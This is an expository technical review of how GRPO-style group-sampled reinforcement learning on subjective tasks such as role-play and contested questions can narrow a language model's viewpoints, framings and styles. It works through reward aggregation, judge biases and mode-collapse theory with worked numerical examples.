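# Loss of response diversity in group-sampled reinforcement learning on subjective tasks

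## How group-sampled training works, and what response diversity means

Group-sampled reinforcement learning trains a language model by comparing several of its answers to the same prompt. A scorer rates each answer, and the training algorithm makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The best-known version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to make a model better at mathematics. Developers have since applied it to tasks with no correct answer to check against, such as role-play, creative writing and open-ended conversation.

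On tasks like these, the score reflects a taste or a value judgment. Training that keeps pushing a model toward higher scores may leave it with fewer viewpoints, framings and styles than it started with. Any such reduction in the range of responses is a *narrowing*. *Collapse* is the extreme case, in which one answer nearly takes over.

### From raw text to an assistant

A language model's training begins with pretraining, which adjusts the model's parameters to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for an openly released family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and for the larger model this stage and its extensions took about 47 of the roughly 56 days of training. The result is a base model, which continues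 whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, add more questions, or change the subject.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the replies in example conversations, which makes it something like an assistant. Many developers then apply direct preference optimization (DPO). They supply a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt, and training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. DPO does this without a reinforcement learning stage (*Reasoning Beyond Limits*, 2025). For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the team assembled 200,000 prompts and took the preferred responses from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model about fifty times smaller.

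In reinforcement learning, a model learns from responses it generates during training instead of from a fixed set of pairs. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, used human comparisons of model outputs as the reward signal for fine-tuning GPT-3. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) describe the method in two steps in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* Developers first train a reward model on human comparisons to score responses. They then optimize the policy, the model being trained, to earn a high score, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference model is usually the policy as it was after supervised fine-tuning.

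The usual algorithm for that second step was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). To determine whether to reinforce a response, PPO uses an estimate of how well the policy would normally do at that point. Another network, the value model, provides this estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for dropping the value model. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token of a response, while the value model has to be accurate at every token. GRPO instead uses the average score of several answers to the same prompt as the estimate.

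### One step of GRPO

Suppose the prompt asks for a short poem about autumn and the group size, K, is four. The policy writes four poems, sampling at random so that they can differ. The scorer gives them 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each poem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}$$

Here *i* numbers the responses in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of response *i*, and K is the number of responses. The mean is the group's average reward, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around that average. The advantage, $A_i$, is how many standard deviations response *i* lies above or below the mean. The four poems have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the best gets an advantage of +1.41, the worst gets −1.41, and the two in the middle get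 zero. In a group with a lower average, a poem with a score of 0.7 would get a positive advantage. If all four scores are equal, the fraction becomes zero over zero. Vojnovic and Yun set the advantage to zero in that case, so the model learns nothing from the scores.

Next comes the update. Every token in a response shares that response's advantage, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable. Two devices limit the movement. With one probability ratio per response, a simplification that Vojnovic and Yun also use (*DeepSeekMath* works token by token), the quantity to maximize for a group is

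$$J = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big]$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of response *i* under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, replacing any value outside that range with the nearest limit. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, making a good response more than 20 percent more likely, or a bad one more than 20 percent less likely, does not improve the objective further within one update. The term $D_i$ estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model. It is zero when both give the response the same probability and positive otherwise. Its weight, β, controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference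 model, so a smaller β gives the reward more influence.

Training settings vary considerably. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question with β at 0.04. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a much smaller run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with 8 responses per prompt, β at 0.1, and clipping limits of 0.28 upward and 0.2 downward. Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL penalty to let the policy move more freely, and reported no instability as a result. They also stopped dividing by the standard deviation, because doing so inflates the advantages on prompts where the scores hardly differ.

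In all of these versions, the advantage depends only on the scores, so four poems about the same falling leaf get the same advantages as four poems on unrelated subjects if their scores match.

### From answer keys to judges

In GRPO's first use, *DeepSeekMath* trained a model on about 144,000 mathematics questions and raised its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. A learned reward model scored the answers, but whether an answer was correct did not depend on who or what scored it.

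A *subjective objective* is a training goal on which informed people can reasonably disagree, such as good style or fair treatment of a contested question. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) train small models for role-play. They say that people assess qualities such as creativity, aesthetics and emotional tone by comparing responses, without an absolute standard of correctness. They also want variety for its own sake, and say that a good role-player should be able to answer the same line in several ways and stay in character each time.

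For such goals a developer needs a substitute for the answer key, either a reward model or an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores or compares responses, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. How either one turns many people's differing preferences into a single number is a separate problem. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) applies GRPO to 13,221 writing requests and scores the responses with a trained reward model. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses one model to generate a weighted rubric for each prompt and a judge to score every response in the group against it. Ettinger and colleagues combined tasks with and without checkable answers in one run, using rules and test cases to check mathematics and code, and a judge to score the quality of open-ended chat responses from 0 to 1 without a reference answer.

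*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same arrangement at a major laboratory. DeepSeek trains separate specialist models with GRPO, and on tasks that are hard to verify, a generative reward model reasons about the responses before scoring them using rubrics. The same network writes and judges the responses, and reinforcement learning improves it in both roles. DeepSeek then distils more than ten specialists into one final model by training it to match their output probabilities. Users interact only with the final model, so any effect of GRPO on the specialists' response diversity reaches them through distillation.

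### What can narrow, and where it shows

Answers to a subjective question, such as whether a city should ban private cars from its centre, can differ in viewpoint, framing and style. They can be for the ban, against it, or for it with exemptions. They can treat it as a matter of air quality, shopkeepers' income or access for disabled residents. Their style can range from a blunt paragraph to a cautious essay. A model can lose variety in one of these respects and keep it in the others. For example, it might still present both sides but always discuss them in terms of economics.

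It matters just as much whether diversity is measured within one response or across many. Suppose one model answers the car question every time with the same even-handed survey of four positions, while another argues for the ban in half of its runs and against it in the other half, never mentioning the opposing case. The first model has wide *coverage within a response*, meaning that a single answer presents many distinct defensible perspectives. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this property Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of positions that a public treats as reasonable. But the first model has almost no *spread across samples*, which is how much responses to the same prompt differ. The second model has wide spread but poor coverage, because each user sees only one side of the argument even though both sides appear across users.

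Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) found a similar contrast in real models. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, they asked the base and chat versions of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, 434 short controversial questions five times each, and had GPT-4 sort the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly took one side. The chat model mostly answered "both", and did so far more consistently across samples. Its answers were also about eleven times as long. The training that made Llama 2 an assistant therefore reduced variation between answers but increased the range of views within each one. These are small, old models that predate GRPO, and the result doesn't show what group sampling does. It does show that a description of a model as "less diverse" should specify whether that means across answers or within them.

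Evaluations can favour one sense of diversity without anyone intending it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that OP-Bench, a pluralism benchmark, originally had its judge estimate whether a single user would feel that the entire response represented their view. On such a test, a response that takes the user's side often scores higher than one that surveys several views. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to give credit for including the user's view among others.

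*Steerability* is a model's ability to express a view on request, even if that view is absent from its default answers. The surveying model, for example, may write an excellent case against the ban for a user who asks for one. Coverage and spread don't measure steerability, and a model can keep it while its default answers become uniform.

Diversity can also shrink across models, in which case users gain little by switching from one company's assistant to another's. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to open-ended queries and looked at the 50 most similar responses to each query. On average, these came from about eight models. If the models were fully distinct, each one's responses would have formed a separate cluster. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much the study's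 similarity scores prove. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and format, so they get high scores on an automatic similarity measure even when their ideas differ. In their tests, 20 to 32 percent of pairs with different ideas passed the study's threshold for convergence. The original same-prompt pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some effect remains, but nobody collected human answers to show how much similarity is normal.

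In their own data, variety lay largely within responses, with very little between them. They asked 15 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time, and 604 of the 750 responses compared it to a river. The responses contained 37 different comparisons in all, but 26 of these appeared only in responses that listed several metaphors, a habit of five of the models. Among the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, 85 percent compared time to a river.

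### Intended and unintended narrowing

Training is meant to narrow a model's responses in some ways. A base model's answers to an arithmetic problem include many wrong ones, and training should remove these, along with abusive and incoherent responses. It should also remove responses like the example Lake and colleagues give, in which a base model answers a question with a block of JSON, a data format for software.

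Lake and colleagues also tested whether this kind of clean-up explains the apparent loss of variety. For each of 50 open-ended questions, they drew five answers from the Llama 2 base model for each answer from the chat model. GPT-4 then rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of its content the chat answer already covered. Base answers with new content tended to be unhelpful, and helpful ones tended to repeat what the chat model had written. They conclude that most of the drop comes from quality control and from merging several answers into one longer answer. This conclusion depends on GPT-4's helpfulness ratings. If those ratings matched the human preferences used to train the chat model, the test would not have counted the disappearance of an unusual but defensible answer as a loss.

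More variety is not always better on contested questions either. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* warns that a badly drawn Overton window leads to false balance, in which a fringe claim gets equal standing with a well-supported one. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of the views a model presents that people actually support or regard as defensible. If people defend five positions on the car ban and a model presents three of them along with one that nobody holds, its coverage is three fifths and its validity is three quarters. Training that removed any one of the model's four positions would narrow the answer by the same amount, but it would improve the answer if it removed the invented position and worsen it if it removed a real one. The result also depends on who draws up the list of five.

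Unintended narrowing is the loss of answers that informed people would accept and that no one decided to remove. Examples include a defensible minority position, an unfashionable framing, or a plain style when the judge gives higher scores to answers with headings. The central question is whether group-sampled training on subjective objectives causes such losses, in addition to removing the bad answers it is meant to remove. If it does, the next questions are which part of the procedure is responsible and whether changing the training or the prompt can restore the missing answers.

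## How people's disagreement becomes a single reward

GRPO needs one number for each response in a group. People who disagree about a response would give it different numbers, so their disagreement has to be lost before GRPO computes the advantages. The stage at which this happens depends on whether the developer gets the score from a reward model fitted to people's preferences, an LLM judge with a rubric, or comparisons between the responses in the group.

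### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

To build a reward model, a developer shows annotators pairs of responses and records which one they prefer. The usual way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives each response a reward, *r*, and sets the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

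Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose that two answers about the car ban differ only in framing, and 55 percent of annotators prefer framing A to framing B. Solving the formula for the difference between the rewards gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20$$

The reward model might then score A at 1.2 and B at 1.0. That gap of 0.2 implies that annotators pick A about 55 percent of the time, but it would be the same whether 55 percent of them firmly preferred A and the rest firmly preferred B, or every annotator found the framings almost equally good and picked A 55 percent of the time. The training algorithm receives only the scores, and optimization can turn even a small gap into a strong preference for A.

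Some disagreement disappears before anyone fits a model. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) averages the annotators' judgments of each pair into one overall preference. In 7.4 percent of samples, the resulting label is "no preference" even though the two responses' helpfulness scores differ by a point or more, probably because opposing judgments cancelled out. The label can therefore mean either that the annotators had little preference or that they disagreed.

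### Rubrics and contests within the group

With an LLM judge, the disagreement can disappear before there are any responses to score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, used GRPO and several related methods to train models on moral dilemmas with rubrics written by experts. Their judge decides whether a response meets each item in the rubric, and the reward is

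$$r = \frac{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i\, j_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i} - \frac{\sum_{w_i<0} |w_i|\, j_i}{\sum_{w_i<0} |w_i|}$$

Here $j_i$ is 1 if the response meets item *i* and 0 if it does not, and $w_i$ is the item's weight, which is negative for faults. Suppose a rubric for a medical dilemma gives a weight of 3 to discussing the patient's wishes and 2 to discussing the family's. A response with no faults gets 0.6 if it discusses only the patient's wishes and 0.4 if it discusses only the family's. A reader with the opposite priorities would reverse the order, but the rubric's author has already chosen the weights, and nobody has counted how many people would disagree with them.

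A careful rubric can preserve some of this disagreement. The rubrics in this study score the considerations and trade-offs in a response and allow more than one defensible resolution, so responses with opposite conclusions can earn the same reward. This protects variety in conclusions more than variety in considerations. The judge that applies the rubric also introduces errors. GPT-5 was too expensive to use throughout training, so the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate its judgments. The smaller model agreed with GPT-5 87 percent of the time on everyday dilemmas and 69 percent on dilemmas that called for reasoning within a particular ethical theory.

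In their role-play training, Cao and colleagues compare responses in pairs instead of giving each an absolute score. They randomly divide each group of responses into pairs, and a judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped. A response that wins both times gets a positive reward and its opponent a negative one. If the verdict changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie and the update excludes both responses. The algorithm then normalizes the rewards into advantages. Leaving aside an adjustment for length and a diversity bonus, two decided pairs produce advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1.

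This method discards even the margin that a Bradley–Terry model keeps. A framing that 55 percent of people prefer gets the same reward as one that 95 percent prefer, provided the judge picks each in both orders. The tie rule may catch some close calls, but it detects verdicts that depend on presentation order rather than disagreement among people.

### Hidden context

The theory of what happens to disagreement is most developed for fitted reward models. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include an annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator followed, and any lapses of judgment.

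Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of users lose one unit of utility when an answer mentions the grant and the other 20 percent gain twenty. Mentioning it then raises average utility by 3.2 units. But the comparisons record only which answer each user prefers, not how much it matters to them. They favour leaving the grant out by 80 to 20, so the fitted reward for mentioning it is lower by ln 4, or about 1.39.

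With more than two answers, the fitted reward ranks them by *Borda count*, an answer's average probability of winning a comparison against each of the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this assuming unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. In practice, none of these conditions holds exactly.

The majority's favourite does not always get the highest reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that an option can beat every other one head-to-head and still not rank first under Borda count. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival with 60 percent of the vote. B loses to A but beats C every time, so its average win rate is 70 percent and it gets the highest reward. Without C in the comparison, A would come first.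 The taste the reward reflects therefore depends partly on which responses the developer showed people.

When hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the fitted reward still orders answers by their average utility. Contested questions are unlikely to meet this condition, because some answers divide people much more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, so a better fitting method would not solve the problem in general.

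A reward model can keep a record of the disagreement. In *distributional preference learning*, the model outputs a range of possible utilities for each response, for example as a mean and a variance. The paper of that name tested the method on preference data from Anthropic in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The model's input did not include which instruction applied to which pair. The responses explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the conflict was visible in the model's output. However, GRPO's advantage formula needs one number per response, so a developer would still have to reduce the range to a single value.

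### Minorities and averages

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues make the case against a single reward in terms of groups of people. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, divide the population into groups with their own preferences and show that fitting one reward model aims at the groups' weighted average. They then derive a minimum for the loss that a group suffers when a policy is optimized for the shared reward instead of the group's own:

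$$\text{loss} \ \geq\ c\,\varepsilon\,(1-\eta)$$

The group's share of the population is η, and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. The constant *c* depends on the KL weight and on properties of the models. The minimum rises as the group becomes smaller or its preferences become more distinctive. The paper calls this an impossibility result. It rules out serving a distinctive minority perfectly, assuming a finite number of groups, a reward that is a linear function of bounded features, and a policy that optimizes its objective exactly. Experiments are needed to measure how much a minority loses in practice.

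In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators with different preferences. The researchers trained a reward model on mixtures of the two groups' choices and measured how often it predicted each group's.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

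Most of the drop occurs between the first two rows. When the minority makes up a third of the annotators, the reward model already predicts their preferences no better than chance. Real annotators rarely divide so cleanly into two groups, so the simulation may partly explain why the drop is so abrupt.

The proposed remedy clusters the annotators, fits one reward model per cluster, and at each step trains the policy for whichever group it currently serves worst. In another comparison, GPT-4 judged the trained models against the 7-billion-parameter model they started from. On the minority's preferences, the model trained with this method won 60.0 percent of the time, compared with 45.1 percent for the model trained with a single reward on the 10:1 mixture. On the majority's preferences, the rates were 57.5 and 55.1 percent. However, the method looks for one policy that is acceptable to both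 groups, and that policy's responses may or may not be varied.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, set a lower bar and ask whether these methods at least satisfy users on average. They define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect. In their model, each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and makes choices according to a personal Bradley–Terry formula. A parameter, here called *s*, controls how consistently users pick what they prefer. (They write it as β, but it has nothing to do with the KL weight.)

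Their proof uses a population like this one. With *s* = 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99 percent of the time, and an answer worth 0.1 over one worth 0 about 62 percent of the time. For a fifth of users, one special answer is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0. For everyone else, the special answer is worth 0 and each of the others is worth 0.1. Every answer, including the special one, then wins almost half of its comparisons. The comparison data therefore don't favour the special answer, although its average utility is 0.20 and that of each other answer is only 0.08. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but choices between two answers barely reflect that difference.

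When each user supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about *s*/2. RLHF's worst case is higher. It is at least about *s* for large *s* when nothing limits how far the policy may move from the reference model, and it can grow exponentially when there is a limit. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the *s*/2 minimum with or without the limit. It skips the reward model and looks for a policy whose answers are preferred at least half the time over those of any other permitted policy. These results are for the worst case with unlimited data, analysed one prompt at a time. The exponential growth occurs only if annotators mostly compare against an answer that the reference model almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the reference model's own answers.

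Low distortion would not guarantee variety either. If there were no limit on how far training could move the policy, a policy that always gave the answer with the highest average utility would have a distortion of exactly 1, even though it had collapsed completely. The theory therefore concerns whose preferences a reward represents, but whether the policy concentrates on one answer depends on the training objective.

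### A preference for the familiar

If annotators' shared tastes had nothing to do with how common an answer is, a single reward might favour an unusual answer as often as a usual one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper better known for the prompting method in its title, argue that people favour familiar text, which they call *typicality bias*. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before and what is easy to process. The paper models the reward of response *i* as

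$$r_i = u_i + \alpha \log p_i$$

plus a noise term. Here $u_i$ is the response's real usefulness, and $p_i$ is the probability that a base model would write it in reply to the prompt. If α is positive, the more predictable of two equally useful responses gets the higher reward.

The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. The estimate was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07. Equally correct responses may not be equally useful, because the more predictable one may also be clearer or more complete. Even so, a bias toward familiar responses would matter most on subjective tasks. If a hundred jokes were about equally good, raters would consistently favor the more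 familiar ones.

An LLM judge doesn't necessarily inherit this preference. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each training stage, both as writers of short stories and as judges of them. The stories became more predictable over training, but the judges' preference for predictable stories hardly changed. By the central estimates, no trained judge became even one percentage point more likely to pick the more predictable of two stories. Because the study used only ten story prompts, the data can't rule out a shift of up to about five points on the pairs that differed most in predictability.

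Training also made the judges more susceptible to the influence of story length and display order. When asked which story was "more creative", every trained judge failed a basic check comparing stories with versions whose words had been scrambled, and one preferred the scrambled version 87 percent of the time. A policy trained on such a judge could drift toward a particular length, or toward nonsense, even if the judge had no bias for the familiar.

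### Do judges share a taste?

*Artificial Hivemind* compared human judgements of responses to open-ended prompts with automated scores. It collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses, and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of responses. The automated scores came from 56 language models (based on the probability each assigned to the response), six reward models and four LLM judges. These scores correlated less well with the average human rating when annotators disagreed strongly, and also when the responses were of similar quality. Part of that drop may be statistical, because an error of the same size lowers the correlation more when human averages are close together. Even so, a reward model that gives different scores to responses people like equally well pushes GRPO towards one of them.

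Scorers can also disagree with most people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated several features that sway preference models and found that the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 percent of evaluations. It traced these biases to the training data, where the features appeared at different rates in preferred and rejected responses.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found that LLM judges largely share the same quirks, so averaging their scores does not cancel them out. Part of their study compares five LLM judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. On linguistic acceptability, the correlation between two judges was 0.36, the same as between two humans, but between a judge and a human it was only 0.21. On whether an answer met verifiable task requirements, the correlation between a judge and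 a human was 0.42, much closer to the 0.47 between two humans. Adding judges moved the average toward the judges' shared taste rather than toward human taste. Training judges on human labels made them use more of the scale but hardly changed which answers they scored highly.

*Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that generative models agree more with each other than with human annotators. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot responses, found that a single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences matched those preferences better than a majority vote of eight judges did.

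*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews the earlier literature and concludes instead that well-prompted judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other, even in subjective domains. One of its main examples is GPT-4, which matched the human consensus more often than individual raters did. Mukherjee and colleagues show that such results depend on what the judge is compared with, since an average of several raters is easier to match than any one of them. Agreement with a consensus is also the wrong test for preserving variety, because it counts every dissenting rater as mistaken. If raters split 55 to 45 on every question, a judge that always sided with the majority would score perfectly.

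LLM judges share preferences only to a degree. *JudgeProfile* (2026) asked 19 LLM judges to compare responses on particular attributes and to choose an overall winner. Pairs of judges that picked different winners still agreed on 86 percent of the attribute judgments, so they seem to assess attributes similarly but weigh them differently. On one request for a home workout, the judges split 8 to 11 over which response was better. A developer who uses one of these judges to train a model adopts its weighting, and the reward does not show that the other judges were divided.

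## Why maximizing reward within groups concentrates answers

If annotators split 55 to 45 between two framings, the reward gap is only 0.20, but a model trained on that reward can end up using the preferred framing almost every time. Any method that maximizes a reward can have this effect, whether or not it samples in groups. GRPO adds other effects because it divides by the group's standard deviation and each group contains only a few answers.

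### The mix of answers that maximizes the objective

If π(y) is the probability that the policy gives response *y* to a prompt, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability for the same response, RLHF's objective is the average reward minus the KL penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The *target distribution* is the mix of responses that maximizes this objective, and so the mix that perfect training would produce. To find it, multiply each of the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward:

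$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The constant *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

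If the reference model uses each of the two framings of the car ban half the time, and framing A's reward is 0.20 higher than framing B's, the odds of A over B in the target distribution are exp(0.20/β). At β = 1, A gets 55 percent, which matches the annotators' split because the Bradley–Terry formula has the same form. With the same annotator preferences, A gets 88 percent at β = 0.1 and about 99 percent at β = 0.04.

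GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give this exponential as one of two reasons why even perfect training may produce little variety. With β at 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. No user will ever see the other response, whose probability is below 10⁻⁴³. The optimal policy still can't collapse completely, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula, because every response that the reference model might give keeps a probability above zero.

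Their other reason concerns two answers with equal rewards. The exponentials cancel, so the answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. This preserves any existing imbalance without increasing it, and the rarer answer may even become more common in absolute terms. Suppose the reference model gives two acceptable views with equal rewards 54 and 6 percent of the time, and bad answers the other 40 percent. Removing the bad answers would raise the views to 90 and 10 percent, which is still a ratio of nine to one.

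However, rewards on subjective tasks may not be equal. The typicality bias described in *Verbalized Sampling* adds α log *p* to a response's reward. If the reference model has the same probabilities *p* as the base model, the target distribution raises each probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β and one of two equally useful views is 9 times as likely as the other, it becomes 81 times as likely, and the rarer view drops from 10 percent to about 1 percent.

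When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which answer the trained policy prefers. If the reference model used framing A only 10 percent of the time, A would become more likely than B once β fell below about 0.09. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a small simulation with two good answers, where the formula predicted a switch at β = 0.132. The trained policy's preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

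The formula also predicts which kind of variety training will reduce. Suppose a judge gives an extra 0.20 to answers with headings but scores both sides of the car question equally. At β = 0.04, a model that initially used headings half the time would use them 99 percent of the time after training. The two sides would keep their original shares, so a developer who measured only viewpoints would not detect the loss of variety.

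### Whether maximizing expected reward is enough for collapse

Some developers use no KL penalty, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. With β at zero, more than one policy is optimal when several answers share the highest reward. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove this for tasks where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A policy that always gives the same correct answer gets the same average reward as one that divides its probability evenly among all the correct answers. The objective doesn't distinguish between these policies, so which one training reaches depends on how the updates work.

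Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these updates always lead to collapse. In their simplified model, each possible answer has an adjustable number called a logit, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Training changes the logits in the direction that raises average reward fastest. For answer *i*, the rate of change is $p_i a_i$, where $p_i$ is its probability and $a_i$ is its reward minus the policy's average. The ratio between any two answers therefore changes according to

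$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

The probabilities on the right-hand side create a feedback loop. Of two equally good answers, the more common one gets the larger update, which makes it even more common. Suppose two good answers with a reward of 1 start at 30 and 10 percent, and one bad answer with a reward of 0 starts at 60 percent. Under the equation, by the time the bad answer has fallen to 1 percent, the good answers are at 95 and 4 percent. If they had kept their original ratio of 3 to 1, as in the target distribution of RLHF, they would be at about 74 and 25 percent.

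Sinha and colleagues found a similar result in a grid world where two destinations gave the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. A policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training, but by the end it almost always went to the destination with more paths, despite an entropy bonus, which is extra reward for keeping choices random. A viewpoint that a model can express in many ways might have a similar advantage over one with fewer natural phrasings, although a grid world is very different from language.

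The paper calls collapse inevitable, but this depends on the assumptions. It states that its equation holds with or without KL regularization, provided the objective is still expected return. But adding the KL penalty changes the objective, and for any β above zero the exponential formula gives the optimum, which preserves the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers. The paper acknowledges elsewhere that the penalty opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning.

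*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), another theoretical analysis, finds no consistent pressure toward the more common answer. It describes GRPO as neutrally stable among equally correct answers, meaning that their ratio stays the same on average, but no force corrects chance shifts. The two analyses make different assumptions about how an update affects probabilities. In the softmax model, a common answer's probability grows by a larger percentage than that of a rare answer with the same advantage. If both grew by the same percentage, their ratio would stay constant. Neither assumption exactly fits a language model, because its answers share parameters and reinforcing one response also changes the probability of similar ones. Both analyses predict a loss of variety, the first through steady pressure toward common answers and the second through accumulated chance shifts.

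### Rare views in small groups

GRPO can directly reinforce only the answers it samples. If a model expresses a view in 2 percent of its responses, the chance that at least one of eight sampled responses contains it is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15 percent. With the 64 responses per question used in *DeepSeekMath*, the chance would be about 73 percent.

When a group contains no example of a rare view, that view usually loses probability without being scored. Suppose a model gives a common acceptable view 68 percent of the time, a rare acceptable view 2 percent and bad answers 30 percent, and a judge gives acceptable answers 1 and bad ones 0. About 85 percent of groups of eight will have no example of the rare view. A typical one has six examples of the common view, each with an advantage of +0.58, and two bad answers, each with −1.73. Suppose the update raises the common view's logit by 0.1 and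 lowers the bad answers' logit by 0.1. The rare view's logit stays the same because the group has no example of it. After the softmax rescales the probabilities to sum to one, the common view has 72.1 percent, the bad answers 26.0 percent and the rare view 1.92 percent. Acceptable answers have risen from 70 to 74 percent overall, but the rare view has become slightly less common.

A rare view can lose probability even when it appears in the group. If one of the six acceptable answers expressed the rare view and the other five expressed the common view, all six would get the same advantage, but the common view's logit would rise five times as much. The rare view's probability would still fall, to 1.97 percent. Early in training, when bad answers are more common than good ones, unsampled answers can instead gain probability, because pushing down the bad answers frees more probability than the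 sampled good answers take up.

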